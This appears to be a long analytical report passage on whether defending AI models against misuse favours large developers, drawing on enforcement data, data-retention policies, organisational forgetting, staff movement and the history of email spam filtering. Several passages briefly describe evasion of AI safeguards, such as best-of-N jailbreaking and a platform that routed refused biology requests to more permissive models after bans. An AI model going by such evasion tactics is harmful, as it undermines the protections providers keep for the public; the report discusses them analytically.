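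On statistical grounds alone, more data should bring diminishing returns. The error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a provider with 100 times the data has a tenth of the error. Studies of real firms also suggest diminishing returns. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Patrick Bajari and colleagues, 2019) examined Amazon's sales forecasts and found that forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, though by less and less, while data on more products in the same category hardly helped. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, 2017) examined search engines that changed how long they kept their logs and found little evidence that keeping them for a shorter time made results less accurate.

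But attackers change their behaviour to defeat a classifier, whereas Amazon's customers aren't trying to defeat its sales forecasts. A really new method of attack puts every provider back near the start of the learning curve, where extra data is most useful, so high traffic stays valuable for longer than the studies of shopping and search would suggest. New methods also make old data less valuable, so a company with five years of logs about abandoned attacks has less of a head start than it seems. An entrant that grows quickly will soon have a good supply of logs about current attacks.

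### Why bans do not measure attacks

Anthropic's count of banned accounts is the only long public series on enforcement at a leading developer, but it may not be a good measure of experience. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (February 2025 update), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 update), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 update), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 update).

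The company probably did not learn eight times as much in early 2026 as in late 2025. It doesn't break the bans down by reason, and its list of reasons has grown. In 2025 it mentioned only its usage policy, which covers harmful uses. Since January 2026 it has also listed its terms of service and its rule against use from unsupported countries, so the total could include accounts banned only because of where their owners were. The company probably also banned more accounts by mistake. Between the last two periods, successful appeals rose from 1,700 to 42,000, or from 3 to 11 percent of all appeals.

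A single attacker can also account for thousands of bans. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, one network that resold access to its models ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced them as the company shut them down. Conversely, one account in the September report was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some attackers don't appear in the count of bans because they work through someone else's account. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

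Much of the rule-breaking is evidently commercial. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's filing to go public, that customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Hackers and fraudsters are unlikely to be spending that much. Resale to unsupported countries and the copying of models seem likelier explanations. Anthropic learned so much about cyberattacks from only 832 accounts, while it banned more than two million in 2025 alone.

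### Each provider sees a fragment

Even a very large provider sees only what attackers do on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a growing number of attackers who used several companies' models. One group used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and also asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In another case, OpenAI found that an actor it had banned the year before was behind a propaganda operation that Anthropic had exposed. It made the connection only because Anthropic had published a detailed report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes attackers who use different models at different stages of an operation.

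A fraudulent dating business that Anthropic discovered in April 2026 shows how little a provider can learn when it sees only part of an operation. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the conversations, under instructions that looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people hired to make video calls, and an image model produced the profile pictures. The company behind the image model would have seen innocent-looking requests for portraits.

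The chikungunya platform's developers automated the switching. They had the platform send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse, and after the bans they changed it to send biology questions straight to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Anthropic could still study the platform's code, much of which Claude had written, but the most informative requests were now going to other models.

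No provider's traffic contains the whole attack, which weakens the case that scale improves defence. The largest provider still has an advantage, since it will often hold the largest piece and has more investigators to work out what that piece is part of. Anthropic and OpenAI also pass details of some cases to other companies, and formal agreements between developers could make such sharing routine. Without such sharing, a small provider that receives only the requests for portraits has little to investigate.

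### Privacy and the thirty-day log

Many business customers insist on zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. The provider then has no record of those exchanges to learn from. Attackers such as the chikungunya platform have used zero-retention services to hide the content of their requests.

Anthropic decided that it could not accept this for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since 9 June 2026 the company has kept prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero retention. It already kept consumers' conversations. Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker keeps submitting the same request with small changes until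 the model answers. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), criminals have also used stolen customer accounts to attack the customers themselves, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

With the traffic assumed earlier, a large provider's 30-day log would contain about 300 examples of the rare attack at any time, and a small provider's would contain about three. A provider can keep flagged conversations for longer, but the small provider's software has little chance of detecting a pattern worth flagging from three examples.

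Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's warning that its data-retention rule could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not adopt the same rule. Many businesses did decline to use Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, refused to test the model because doing so would have exposed the benchmark's private questions. Anthropic therefore gave up customers to get the data, and a rival that promised to keep none could win them. The simplest version of the learning argument leaves out this tradeoff because it assumes that a provider automatically gets data from the customers it serves.

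Both companies have since looked for a compromise. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software scans it and sends flags to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read it. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends that option to Fable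 5.2, released in November. For now, Anthropic sees less of this traffic than its June rule was meant to provide.

These designs preserve a provider's ability to detect attacks better than its ability to learn from them. An alert that reads "credential theft, severe" lets a provider suspend an account, but it doesn't contain the wording of the attack, so the provider can't turn it into a training example. OpenAI allows customers to share the content, and some will, particularly when they are the victims. Others will be reluctant to share records they took trouble to keep private. Neither announcement mentions training classifiers on conversations that the company's staff cannot read.

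The large developers nevertheless keep most of their advantage over entrants. They still learn from consumer chatbots and from business customers on ordinary terms. An entrant that sells only to banks and hospitals, and promises them the same privacy, learns very little from its own traffic. It must also build a comparable monitoring system before some of those customers will sign. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers and three cloud companies, and doesn't charge for it. The demand for privacy has thus raised providers' fixed costs, which favours large firms.

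If a bank keeps 30 days of its own monitoring data, this could help entrants, because a new provider's software could in principle study the data before the bank switches. The new provider would then start with some idea of the bank's normal traffic, which the old provider would otherwise have kept to itself.

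## Security know-how and institutional memory

Knowing more about attackers gives a provider an advantage over its rivals only while it retains that knowledge and they can't get it. Employees take some of it with them when they leave, and companies publish more of it. The third premise, that what a company learns stays inside it, is truer of some kinds of knowledge than of others.

### Documents, skill and routines

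Some of what a safety team knows is written down, for example in incident-response playbooks, libraries of attacks that once worked, and test suites that run those attacks against each new model. A rival with copies of these files could use them the same day. Trade-secret law forbids employees to take them, and companies also enforce their own rules. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, reported in October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Anyone who took an attack library to a competitor would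 presumably face a response at least as harsh.

Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't fully write it down. An experienced red-teamer can often tell which odd answer from a model is worth another hour of work. A rival can get this skill by hiring the person. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a red-teamer can move directly from one lab to another.

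Routines are practices that an organisation keeps up even when its staff change. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described them as an organisation's memory, which it keeps by using them. For example, a developer may refuse to launch any model until it has withstood every past attack. A rival can easily copy this rule, but the rule is useless without tools to run the tests and managers who will delay a launch when a model fails. To get a working routine quickly, a company would probably have to hire a whole team, buy another firm, or pay a supplier that already has one.

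### How fast organisations forget

Economists use the term "learning by doing" for the fall in a producer's costs as it gains experience. The usual formula is *y* = *aQ*^(−*b*), where *y* is the cost of one unit, *Q* is the total number of units the firm has produced, and *a* and *b* are constants. If each doubling of *Q* cuts unit cost by 20 percent, *b* is about 0.32. Since *Q* can only rise, the formula doesn't account for firms forgetting what they have learned. To include forgetting, economists replace *Q* with a stock of experience that loses a fraction δ each year and grows with new production.

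*Learning and Forgetting* (C. Lanier Benkard, 2000) estimated δ from the labour Lockheed needed to build each of the roughly 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it made between 1970 and 1984. When production slumped in the mid-1970s, the hours per aircraft rose, which the standard formula cannot explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39 percent of its experience each year. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found much faster forgetting in the American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War. It estimated from monthly records that a yard kept about 75 percent of its knowledge each month, which would leave 3 percent after a year without production.

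Later work casts doubt on both numbers. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used primary records from the National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building, and found a far lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero. The Minneapolis Fed describes research on strikes at the factories that made the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, apparently because supervisors had kept working on the line and still knew how to build the planes. But strikers usually come back, so a strike is a weak test of what happens when people leave for good. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011), a study of ambulance companies, found that staff turnover caused twice as much forgetting as the fading of individual skills.

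If an incumbent AI company and an entrant gain the same amount of experience each year from now on, the incumbent's lead shrinks to (1 − δ)^*t* of its original size after *t* years.

| Source of the rate | Forgotten per year | Lead left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, lowest case | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Illustration | 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| Benkard | 39% | 61% | 23% | 8% |
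| Argote and colleagues | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the incumbent started five years before the entrant. Three years after the entrant arrives, the incumbent has eight years of experience and the entrant has three. If neither company forgets anything and each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20 percent, the entrant pays 37 percent more for the same quality of defence. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, the incumbent retains the equivalent of about 2.5 years of experience and the entrant about 2.0, so the entrant pays 8 percent more.

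Forgetting helps an entrant much less if it sees fewer attacks than the incumbent. If it gains a tenth as much experience each year, its accumulated experience never exceeds a tenth of the incumbent's, and on the same learning curve its costs stay at least twice as high. So forgetting reduces the incumbent's advantage from starting early, but not its advantage from having more traffic.

Know-how may lose its value faster or more slowly at AI companies than at shipyards. Attackers change their methods, so a defender's knowledge goes out of date even if nobody forgets it. But companies can keep old attacks in a test suite and rerun it at little cost.

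Argote and colleagues also measured how knowledge moved between yards. Yards that began later started out more productive than the early ones had, but once running, they gained nothing from what other yards learned. An AI entrant may be in a similar position, since it can begin with what the industry already knows but won't automatically hear about later attacks.

### Where safety staff go

If institutional memory is lost mainly through staff turnover, large developers have reason to worry. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024, was leaving by July 2026. The company moved its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, the second time in less than two years that it had placed them under a research lead. By the same month, several former OpenAI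 employees had gone to Anthropic (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that, across the leading labs, people interested in safety tend to leave for Anthropic or new ventures. Anthropic loses safety staff too. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems.

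There is more data on AI staff in general. An investor's report covered by Fortune (2025) found that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the firm Zeki Data of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 percent took what they knew to three of the industry's best-funded competitors: Anthropic (25 percent), Meta (21 percent) and OpenAI (14 percent).

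*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces AI workers' moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The tenth of firms that hired the most AI staff accounted for 56 percent of these moves in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. But about 27 percent of the most central firms in the US network of AI job moves dropped out of the top tenth each year, compared with about 10 percent in the network for other jobs.

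The evidence on safety staff is thin, because none of these counts separates them from other researchers or measures whether defences improved at the new employer or declined at the old one. The available evidence suggests that hiring mostly narrows the gaps between the leading companies. A start-up can also hire away a good red-teamer, but it has to outbid companies that can offer very valuable stock.

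Founders are the exception, because they can take a whole group with them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after two to four years, according to *Pathways to AGI*, and their company now has the largest share of business spending in Menlo Ventures' figures. This is strong evidence that an incumbent cannot stop its expertise from leaving. But the founders left before ChatGPT existed, when OpenAI had few records of misuse. A group that left today would lose access to far more of them.

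Twitter, now X, is a harsher example of lost staff. After Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, the company cut its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55, according to figures Australia's eSafety Commissioner published in January 2024. X told the regulator that its responses to reports of hateful conduct had slowed by 20 percent for posts and 75 percent for direct messages. Having fewer people would have slowed responses anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from lost knowledge. Still, a large platform cut 224 of its own specialists, and other companies were free to hire them.

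### What published methods leave out

Developers also publish some of their knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues' paper on Anthropic's classifiers shows that a probe that needs little compute can screen traffic for a larger classifier, so an entrant doesn't have to discover this independently. The usual reply is that such papers describe the general method, while the training data and the fine adjustments stay inside the company.

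The reply is right that only a provider with many attackers can collect data on rare attacks, but it is weaker for common ones. Anthropic trained its first classifiers largely on examples that a language model wrote from a list of rules about what to allow and block. An entrant with access to a capable model can do the same. The missing adjustments also matter less than they seem to, since a classifier's threshold depends on what a provider's customers ask. A company that sells to chemists would have to reset Anthropic's threshold even if it knew the value.

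Companies can also publish late, or not at all. Nolan reports that DeepMind introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting. Work that exposed weaknesses in its products, which defenders elsewhere would most want to read, became harder to publish. A six-month delay does little harm to a general technique such as the probe, but attackers may have moved on from a particular attack before anyone else reads the paper about it.

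### Suppliers that learn from many clients

Dave Willner's career shows how expertise gained at a large company can later be sold to others. Willner was head of content policy at Facebook and later head of trust and safety at OpenAI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Dave Willner*, and then co-founded Zentropi, which makes tools for labelling content. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the company's small classifier, which labels content according to a written policy. The classifier is trained to interpret whatever policy it is given instead of memorising one, so a client can change the rules by rewriting the policy, without retraining anything. The newest version is open source and cheap to run at scale, according to ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open safety tools.

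CoPE is a less useful test of whether published methods are enough on their own, because its developers had years of experience at the largest platforms. A team without that background might get worse results following the same paper.

A supplier can also carry lessons from one client to the next. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple studied 36 Pennsylvania pizza stores for a year and a half. The stores belonged to one franchise but had ten different owners. Each store's costs fell as it and other stores with the same owner gained experience, but experience at stores with different owners didn't lower them. Knowledge about jailbreaks probably won't spread between separately owned companies by itself either. A supplier with fifty clients is like an owner with fifty stores, provided its contracts allow it to learn from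 the attacks on each client.

Suppliers can find attacks without a large user base. Lakera, a Swiss start-up, released a free game called Gandalf in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password, and collected tens of millions of attempts. Players don't behave quite like criminals, but they use many of the same tricks. Larger security companies have since acquired several such firms, including Lakera, which Check Point bought in 2025. These buyers already sell to thousands of businesses, so the supply of AI defences may become concentrated among security companies rather than AI developers.

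### Can an entrant rent experience?

AI agents may now be able to do some of the work that used to require experienced people. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent ran the research loop of red-teaming by itself and kept notes. On models held back for the test, its rate of successful attacks was 17 percentage points higher than that of the best of eight earlier methods. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes a wider move from single language models to agents that plan, use tools and remember.

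Building classifiers is getting easier too. In an article for Tech Policy Press, one of CoPE's developers recounts giving Zentropi's software a description of a type of harmful content and some examples, which it used to draft the classifier's policy. The slowest part is now writing down clearly what the classifier should catch. That account comes from a company with a product to sell, but if it is broadly right, a small firm can do in an afternoon what once took a team of labellers and engineers.

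An agent records what it learns in notes and attack code, which a company can keep when its red-teamers resign. A supplier can also sell the same agent to hundreds of firms. An entrant that could never have attracted a dozen leading red-teamers can pay for as many hours of an agent's work as it needs. Part of the fixed cost in the earlier budget therefore becomes something a firm can buy in small amounts.

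The incumbents can run the same agents on more computers, and they can use their own newest models before anyone else has access. But an entrant mostly needs to defend itself well enough to sell its product, which doesn't take as much red-teaming as the leader does.

Agents help less with the steps that follow a successful attack. Someone has to decide which weaknesses matter, fix them without blocking harmless requests, and check whether anyone is exploiting them in real traffic. An agent can draft a fix, but it can't supply logs of attacks the entrant has never received.

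An entrant may also have to pay to use a competitor's model for red-teaming. The most capable models belong to the companies it is trying to challenge, and their safeguards may block an agent that repeatedly writes jailbreaks. Under an arrangement like Anthropic's programme for people who defend systems, a start-up could need its rival's approval to test its own product with the best model available. It could use an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but that model may find fewer of the weaknesses that a well-equipped attacker would find.

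## Spam filtering and the concentration of email

Email providers have spent about thirty years defending a public service against attackers who adapt to each defence, and a few of these providers have become very large. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and argued that economies of scale in preventing spam had helped to concentrate email among several providers. If they are right, email is a close precedent for the idea that robustness concentrates an industry. The main alternative to a large provider is self-hosting, or running one's own mail server. Many organisations have stopped self-hosting, but spam is only one possible reason.

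### From blocklists to sender reputation

In the mid-1990s, administrators fought spam with hand-written rules, such as rejecting any message with a certain phrase in its subject line. Volunteers then began publishing shared blocklists of IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) that had sent spam. When a message arrives, the receiving server checks the sender's address against the list. A server with ten users gets the same result as one with ten million. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the early lists as open to any operator, with fairly transparent criteria and a way to appeal. Some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, including those of innocent senders. Spamhaus, one of the best-known lists, lets small non-commercial operators use its data for free and charges heavy users, so a small operator using it could do as well as a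 large one for less money.

The next step was a filter that learns from examples. The programmer Paul Graham popularised the idea in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). His filter counts how often each word appears in a user's spam and in the user's ordinary mail, and from this estimates the probability *p* that a message containing the word is spam. It then combines the most telling words in a message:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ))

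For example, three words with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.144/(0.144 + 0.016), or 0.9. Graham trained the filter on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones, few enough for one person to collect. He reported that it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. A small operator may even have had an advantage, because spammers can't easily guess which words are typical of one person's mail. Open-source programs such as SpamAssassin soon offered rules, blocklist checks and learned filters in one free package.

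Large providers pulled ahead from the mid-2000s, when spammers began sending from networks of hijacked home computers and varying the wording of their messages. According to Gamba and colleagues, providers responded with classifiers trained on mail pooled from many customers, and the largest providers' advantage grew with their data. They give no figure for the gap, but an example shows why there would be one. Suppose a campaign sends 10 million messages, spread evenly over 2 billion mailboxes. A provider with a billion mailboxes receives 5 million of them and can see that they are variations on one message. An operator with 50 mailboxes receives a quarter of a message on average, so it will usually see one copy or none.

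Providers began to judge the sender as well as the message. Email's original design let anyone write under any name, so providers needed a way to check who the sender was. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain how Google built on these checks. Its system counts the spam and ordinary mail from each domain and IP address, using automatic filters and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". It turns these counts into a reputation score and sends mail from sources with very low scores straight to the spam folder. By 2009 most large service providers used some form of reputation, according to Dark Reading's *MAAWG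 Explains Messaging Reputation Assessment* (2009).

A small operator could check signatures as well as Google could, but it had no comparable record of who sent what. Researchers designed ways for operators to share their records. For instance, *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) proposed a system in which participating organisations pool what they know about senders' past behaviour.

Even Google couldn't rely on the volume of its data alone. Taylor and colleagues report that the source and content of a phishing campaign can change hourly, so a filter has to learn quickly from fairly few examples. Many users never report spam, and if fewer than half of a new campaign's recipients report it, careless sampling can train the filter to classify the campaign as harmless. Extra data on familiar spam presumably brought diminishing returns here too.

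### Who runs email now

Each domain publishes a mail exchanger (MX) record, which names the server that accepts its mail. This name doesn't always reveal the provider, since a company's record may point to a server under its own domain that Google runs. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021), a study led by researchers at the University of California San Diego, therefore used responses from the servers themselves, collected by the team or taken from others' scans. It looked first at the certificate that proves a server's identity, then at the name in the server's greeting, and only then at the MX record. This method failed to identify the right provider for 21 of 1,200 hand-labelled domains. In the hardest group, the MX record alone identified the right provider for only 40 percent of domains.

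They then followed 93,538 domains that stayed among the world's million most popular from June 2017 to June 2021. Google's share rose from 26.2 to 28.5 percent and Microsoft's from 7.9 to 10.8 percent, while self-hosting fell from 11.7 to 7.9 percent. In a separate random sample of .com domains, mostly small sites, the web-hosting company GoDaddy led with 29 percent, but it was losing share while Google and Microsoft gained.

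About 5,300 of the popular domains hosted their own mail in 2017 but not in 2021. Of these, about 1,500 had moved to Google or Microsoft, 1,200 to the Russian company Yandex or another of the hundred largest providers, and 1,000 to smaller ones. The rest had no mail server that responded. Among the domains whose new provider is known, 60 percent had moved to a provider other than Google or Microsoft.

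Several newer counts use different methods. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) classifies the MX records of about 659,000 popular domains. *State of Email DNS 2026* (DNS Archive, 2026) covers 30 million domains of all sizes. *Who is "really" running email?* (Toorop) counts how often computers looked up each provider's mail servers through Quad9, a public lookup service. This comes closer to measuring the flow of mail than counting domains does.

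| Count | What it counts | Google | Microsoft | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | Popular domains | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Toorop, October 2025 | Lookups of mail servers | 11.1% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| DNS Archive, 2026 | Domains of all sizes | 12.0% | 9.6% | not given |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Popular domains | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |

The apparent tripling of self-hosting between 2021 and 2026 reflects differences in how Berezin and Toorop measured it. Berezin relies on the names in MX records, so a company that hides Google's server behind its own name counts as self-hosted. By that looser definition, self-hosting fell from 44.6 percent in 2016 to 22.4 percent, although the list of domains changed in 2022. Toorop's sample is skewed toward the Netherlands and Germany, which produced more than half of the lookups.

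By competition authorities' standards, none of this is very concentrated. The squares of Google's and Microsoft's shares in Berezin's count add up to about 760, and no other provider has more than 1.9 percent, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is below 850. But a count of domains includes gmail.com only once, just as it does a small bakery's domain. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Patringenaru, 2021), a university news article about the San Diego study, cites estimates of 1.5 billion Gmail users and 400 million Outlook users. A count of personal mailboxes would give a much higher index.

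Local companies do better in parts of Europe. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener 2025) found that a local company ranked first in each of the national domains of Estonia, France, Sweden, Switzerland and Slovakia. The top five providers' combined share ranged from 29 percent in Slovakia to 70 percent in Estonia. Google and Microsoft together had only 5 to 18 percent, though both were growing. Estonian email is quite concentrated, but mostly in firms that handle a tiny fraction of Google's traffic.

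### Getting mail delivered

A large provider's filter protects its own users and also determines whether other people's mail reaches them. A small operator with a weak filter can get a better one, but it can't control the large provider's filter. To get its mail through, it can only change how it sends the mail or pay a company with a good reputation to send it.

Fenollosa (2022), in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, describes giving up for this reason. Fenollosa's server had used the same IP address for ten years without sending spam. It used SPF, DKIM and every other recommended measure, and got full marks from a testing service. Fenollosa also joined Google's and Microsoft's programmes for senders and filled in their forms. Mail still disappeared or went to spam, and in September 2022 Fenollosa moved to a large provider. A reader who runs a small family server told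 Berezin about similar trouble with Google and Hotmail.

Other small operators do get their mail delivered. *Email Delivery Statistics*, by the small British hosting company Netweaver, names Hotmail as the biggest source of delivery problems but calls its staff very helpful. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News reports self-hosting email for about 35 years with little trouble. People whose mail arrives have less reason to write about it, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. A proper test would send identical messages from equally well-configured small and large servers and compare how many arrive.

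The written rules don't seem to be the main obstacle. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use SPF and DKIM and to publish a DMARC record, which specifies what receivers should do with mail that fails those checks. Yahoo introduced similar rules. The record can specify no action, and Berezin found the same one-line record of this kind on 58,064 domains. Small operators are exempt from the strictest rules and could meet even those in an afternoon, but many don't. In a scan of public bodies by Lokentra, a little-known security site, only 26 percent of those with self-hosted or unidentified email had a DMARC record, compared with 62 percent of Microsoft's customers. Small operators probably lose some of their mail because of poor configuration.

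Reputation requirements are harder for small senders to meet. Google asks all senders to keep the share of mail that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent. A server that sends 200 messages a day exceeds that limit on any day with one complaint. Small senders also take longer to establish a good record. If a receiver has seen *n* messages from a server and none was spam, it can be 95 percent confident only that the server's spam rate is below about 3/*n*. Lowering that bound to 0.3 percent takes 1,000 messages. A company that sends 10,000 a day reaches that number in under three hours, while a family that sends one a day needs almost three years.

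That can't be the whole explanation in Fenollosa's case, since the server had a ten-year record. Fenollosa blames blocking whole ranges of IP addresses, which makes spam from one address count against all the others in its range.

Large providers have good reasons for much of this. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, enrolled about two dozen machines in services that rent out the internet connections of ordinary households. Customers of those services used the connections to send 549,000 different spam messages to 2.29 million addresses, so it is reasonable for providers to distrust mail from home connections. Providers also have a reason to keep their scores secret, since Taylor and colleagues point out that spammers regularly test whether their messages get through.

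Fenollosa accepts the need for filters but asks for milder penalties, with a ten-minute ban for a first offence and longer bans for repeat offenders. Blocked operators would get a daily notice, and legitimate ones could appeal. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006), by Taylor at Google, describes problems with the company's reputation system and advises senders on how to avoid them. Buchheit, Gmail's creator, was more optimistic. When five large American internet companies planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, he argued in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (2007) that a good reputation system could reliably deliver mail from honest high-volume senders without punishing non-profits or start-ups. Such a system may work less well for low-volume senders, because it has the least data about them.

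The delivery problem very likely hurts small operators more, though nobody quoted here has measured by how much. One reason is that they can't retaliate. A small operator that blocked Gmail would soon lose its customers, while hardly any Gmail users would notice if Gmail blocked the operator.

AI agents that deal with other companies' systems might face this problem, though chatbots don't, because their answers go straight to their own users. Gamba and colleagues compare two bodies that set standards for exchanges between companies' systems. The industry forum where email companies agree on delivery standards restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, is now under a foundation whose governing board consists of platform providers and has no formal place for user organisations. If services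 come to admit only agents with an established reputation, a new AI company could find itself in Fenollosa's position.

### Filtering without the mailbox

An organisation can also buy filtering separately. It points its MX record at a company such as Proofpoint or Mimecast, which removes spam and malicious mail and forwards the rest to the organisation's own server or mailbox provider. Patringenaru reports that such companies handled incoming mail for almost 7 percent of large commercial domains and 17.5 percent of .gov domains in 2021. They can use what they learn from an attack on one customer to protect the others.

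Some customers of specialist filtering companies already have Google's or Microsoft's filter. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unfiltered*, identified 1,601 university and popular commercial domains that bought filtering from a specialist while keeping their mailboxes at Google, Microsoft or Zoho. These organisations pay for filtering twice, partly for extras such as finer control, checks on links and attachments, and detailed reports. If Google's and Microsoft's greater volume of email had given them an unbeatable filter, specialists would have struggled to sell to their customers.

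An attacker can bypass a separate filter by sending messages directly to the mailbox, unless the customer has told its mailbox provider to refuse mail that hasn't passed through the filter. Rao and colleagues found that 80 percent of the domains were open to this. Some of the filtering companies' own instructions were wrong. A customer that buys a separate filter therefore also needs someone who can connect it properly.

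Four suppliers, Proofpoint, Barracuda, Mimecast and Cisco, served 89 percent of the domains that used a separate filter. Even if economies of scale in filtering are real, they may concentrate the market for filters more than the market for mailboxes.

### Price, storage and office software

Gmail became famous for its storage. It opened in 2004 with a free gigabyte, 500 times as much as Hotmail's free accounts. Businesses also like having someone else run their email. A firm of 20 people paying $10 per person a month for email and office software would spend $2,400 a year, perhaps a week or two of an administrator's pay. Self-hosting would take more time than that even without spam, because someone has to install updates, make backups and fix the server when it fails.

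Universities are a useful test because they all receive spam but have made very different choices about who runs their email. *Heads in the Clouds* (Fiebig, Gürses et al., 2021) found that five companies handled email for 78 percent of American research universities in 2020. In June 2021, only 2 percent of German universities and 8 percent of French ones used a cloud-based email provider. Spam evidently didn't force German universities to give up their own servers. DFN, the research network they belong to, offers its members a common spam filter, so they could also share the work of filtering.

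Fiebig and colleagues call filtering a significant selling point for cloud email, but the Dutch universities they describe gave several reasons for moving to Microsoft. Utrecht wanted a common platform for staff and students, and also mentioned security. Nyenrode wanted to unify its computer systems. Eindhoven cited a government letter that had settled its earlier worries about privacy.

Microsoft's growth also suggests that office software influenced which email provider customers chose. In Seijsener's figures for Estonia, Sweden and Switzerland, the number of domains with Microsoft email rose by 94 percent between 2020 and 2025, while the number with Google email rose by 24 percent. If customers had mainly wanted the filter with the most mail to learn from, Google should have grown at least as fast. Many businesses already used Microsoft's office programs and older mail software, and Microsoft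 could sell those businesses office programs and email together as one online subscription.

Rao and colleagues note that organisations have also moved file storage, backups and websites to outside companies over the past decade. Storage and backups have no spam problem, so email would probably have moved even without spam, though perhaps more slowly.

### Answers to the five questions

Filtering improves with volume, mainly because a large provider can recognise a spam campaign from its many copies and knows more senders. It is unclear how much this improves the result for users, and a small operator can get most of the benefit from blocklists, open-source software and paid filters. Good delivery is harder to buy, although a small operator can send its mail through an established service if it accepts depending on that company's reputation.

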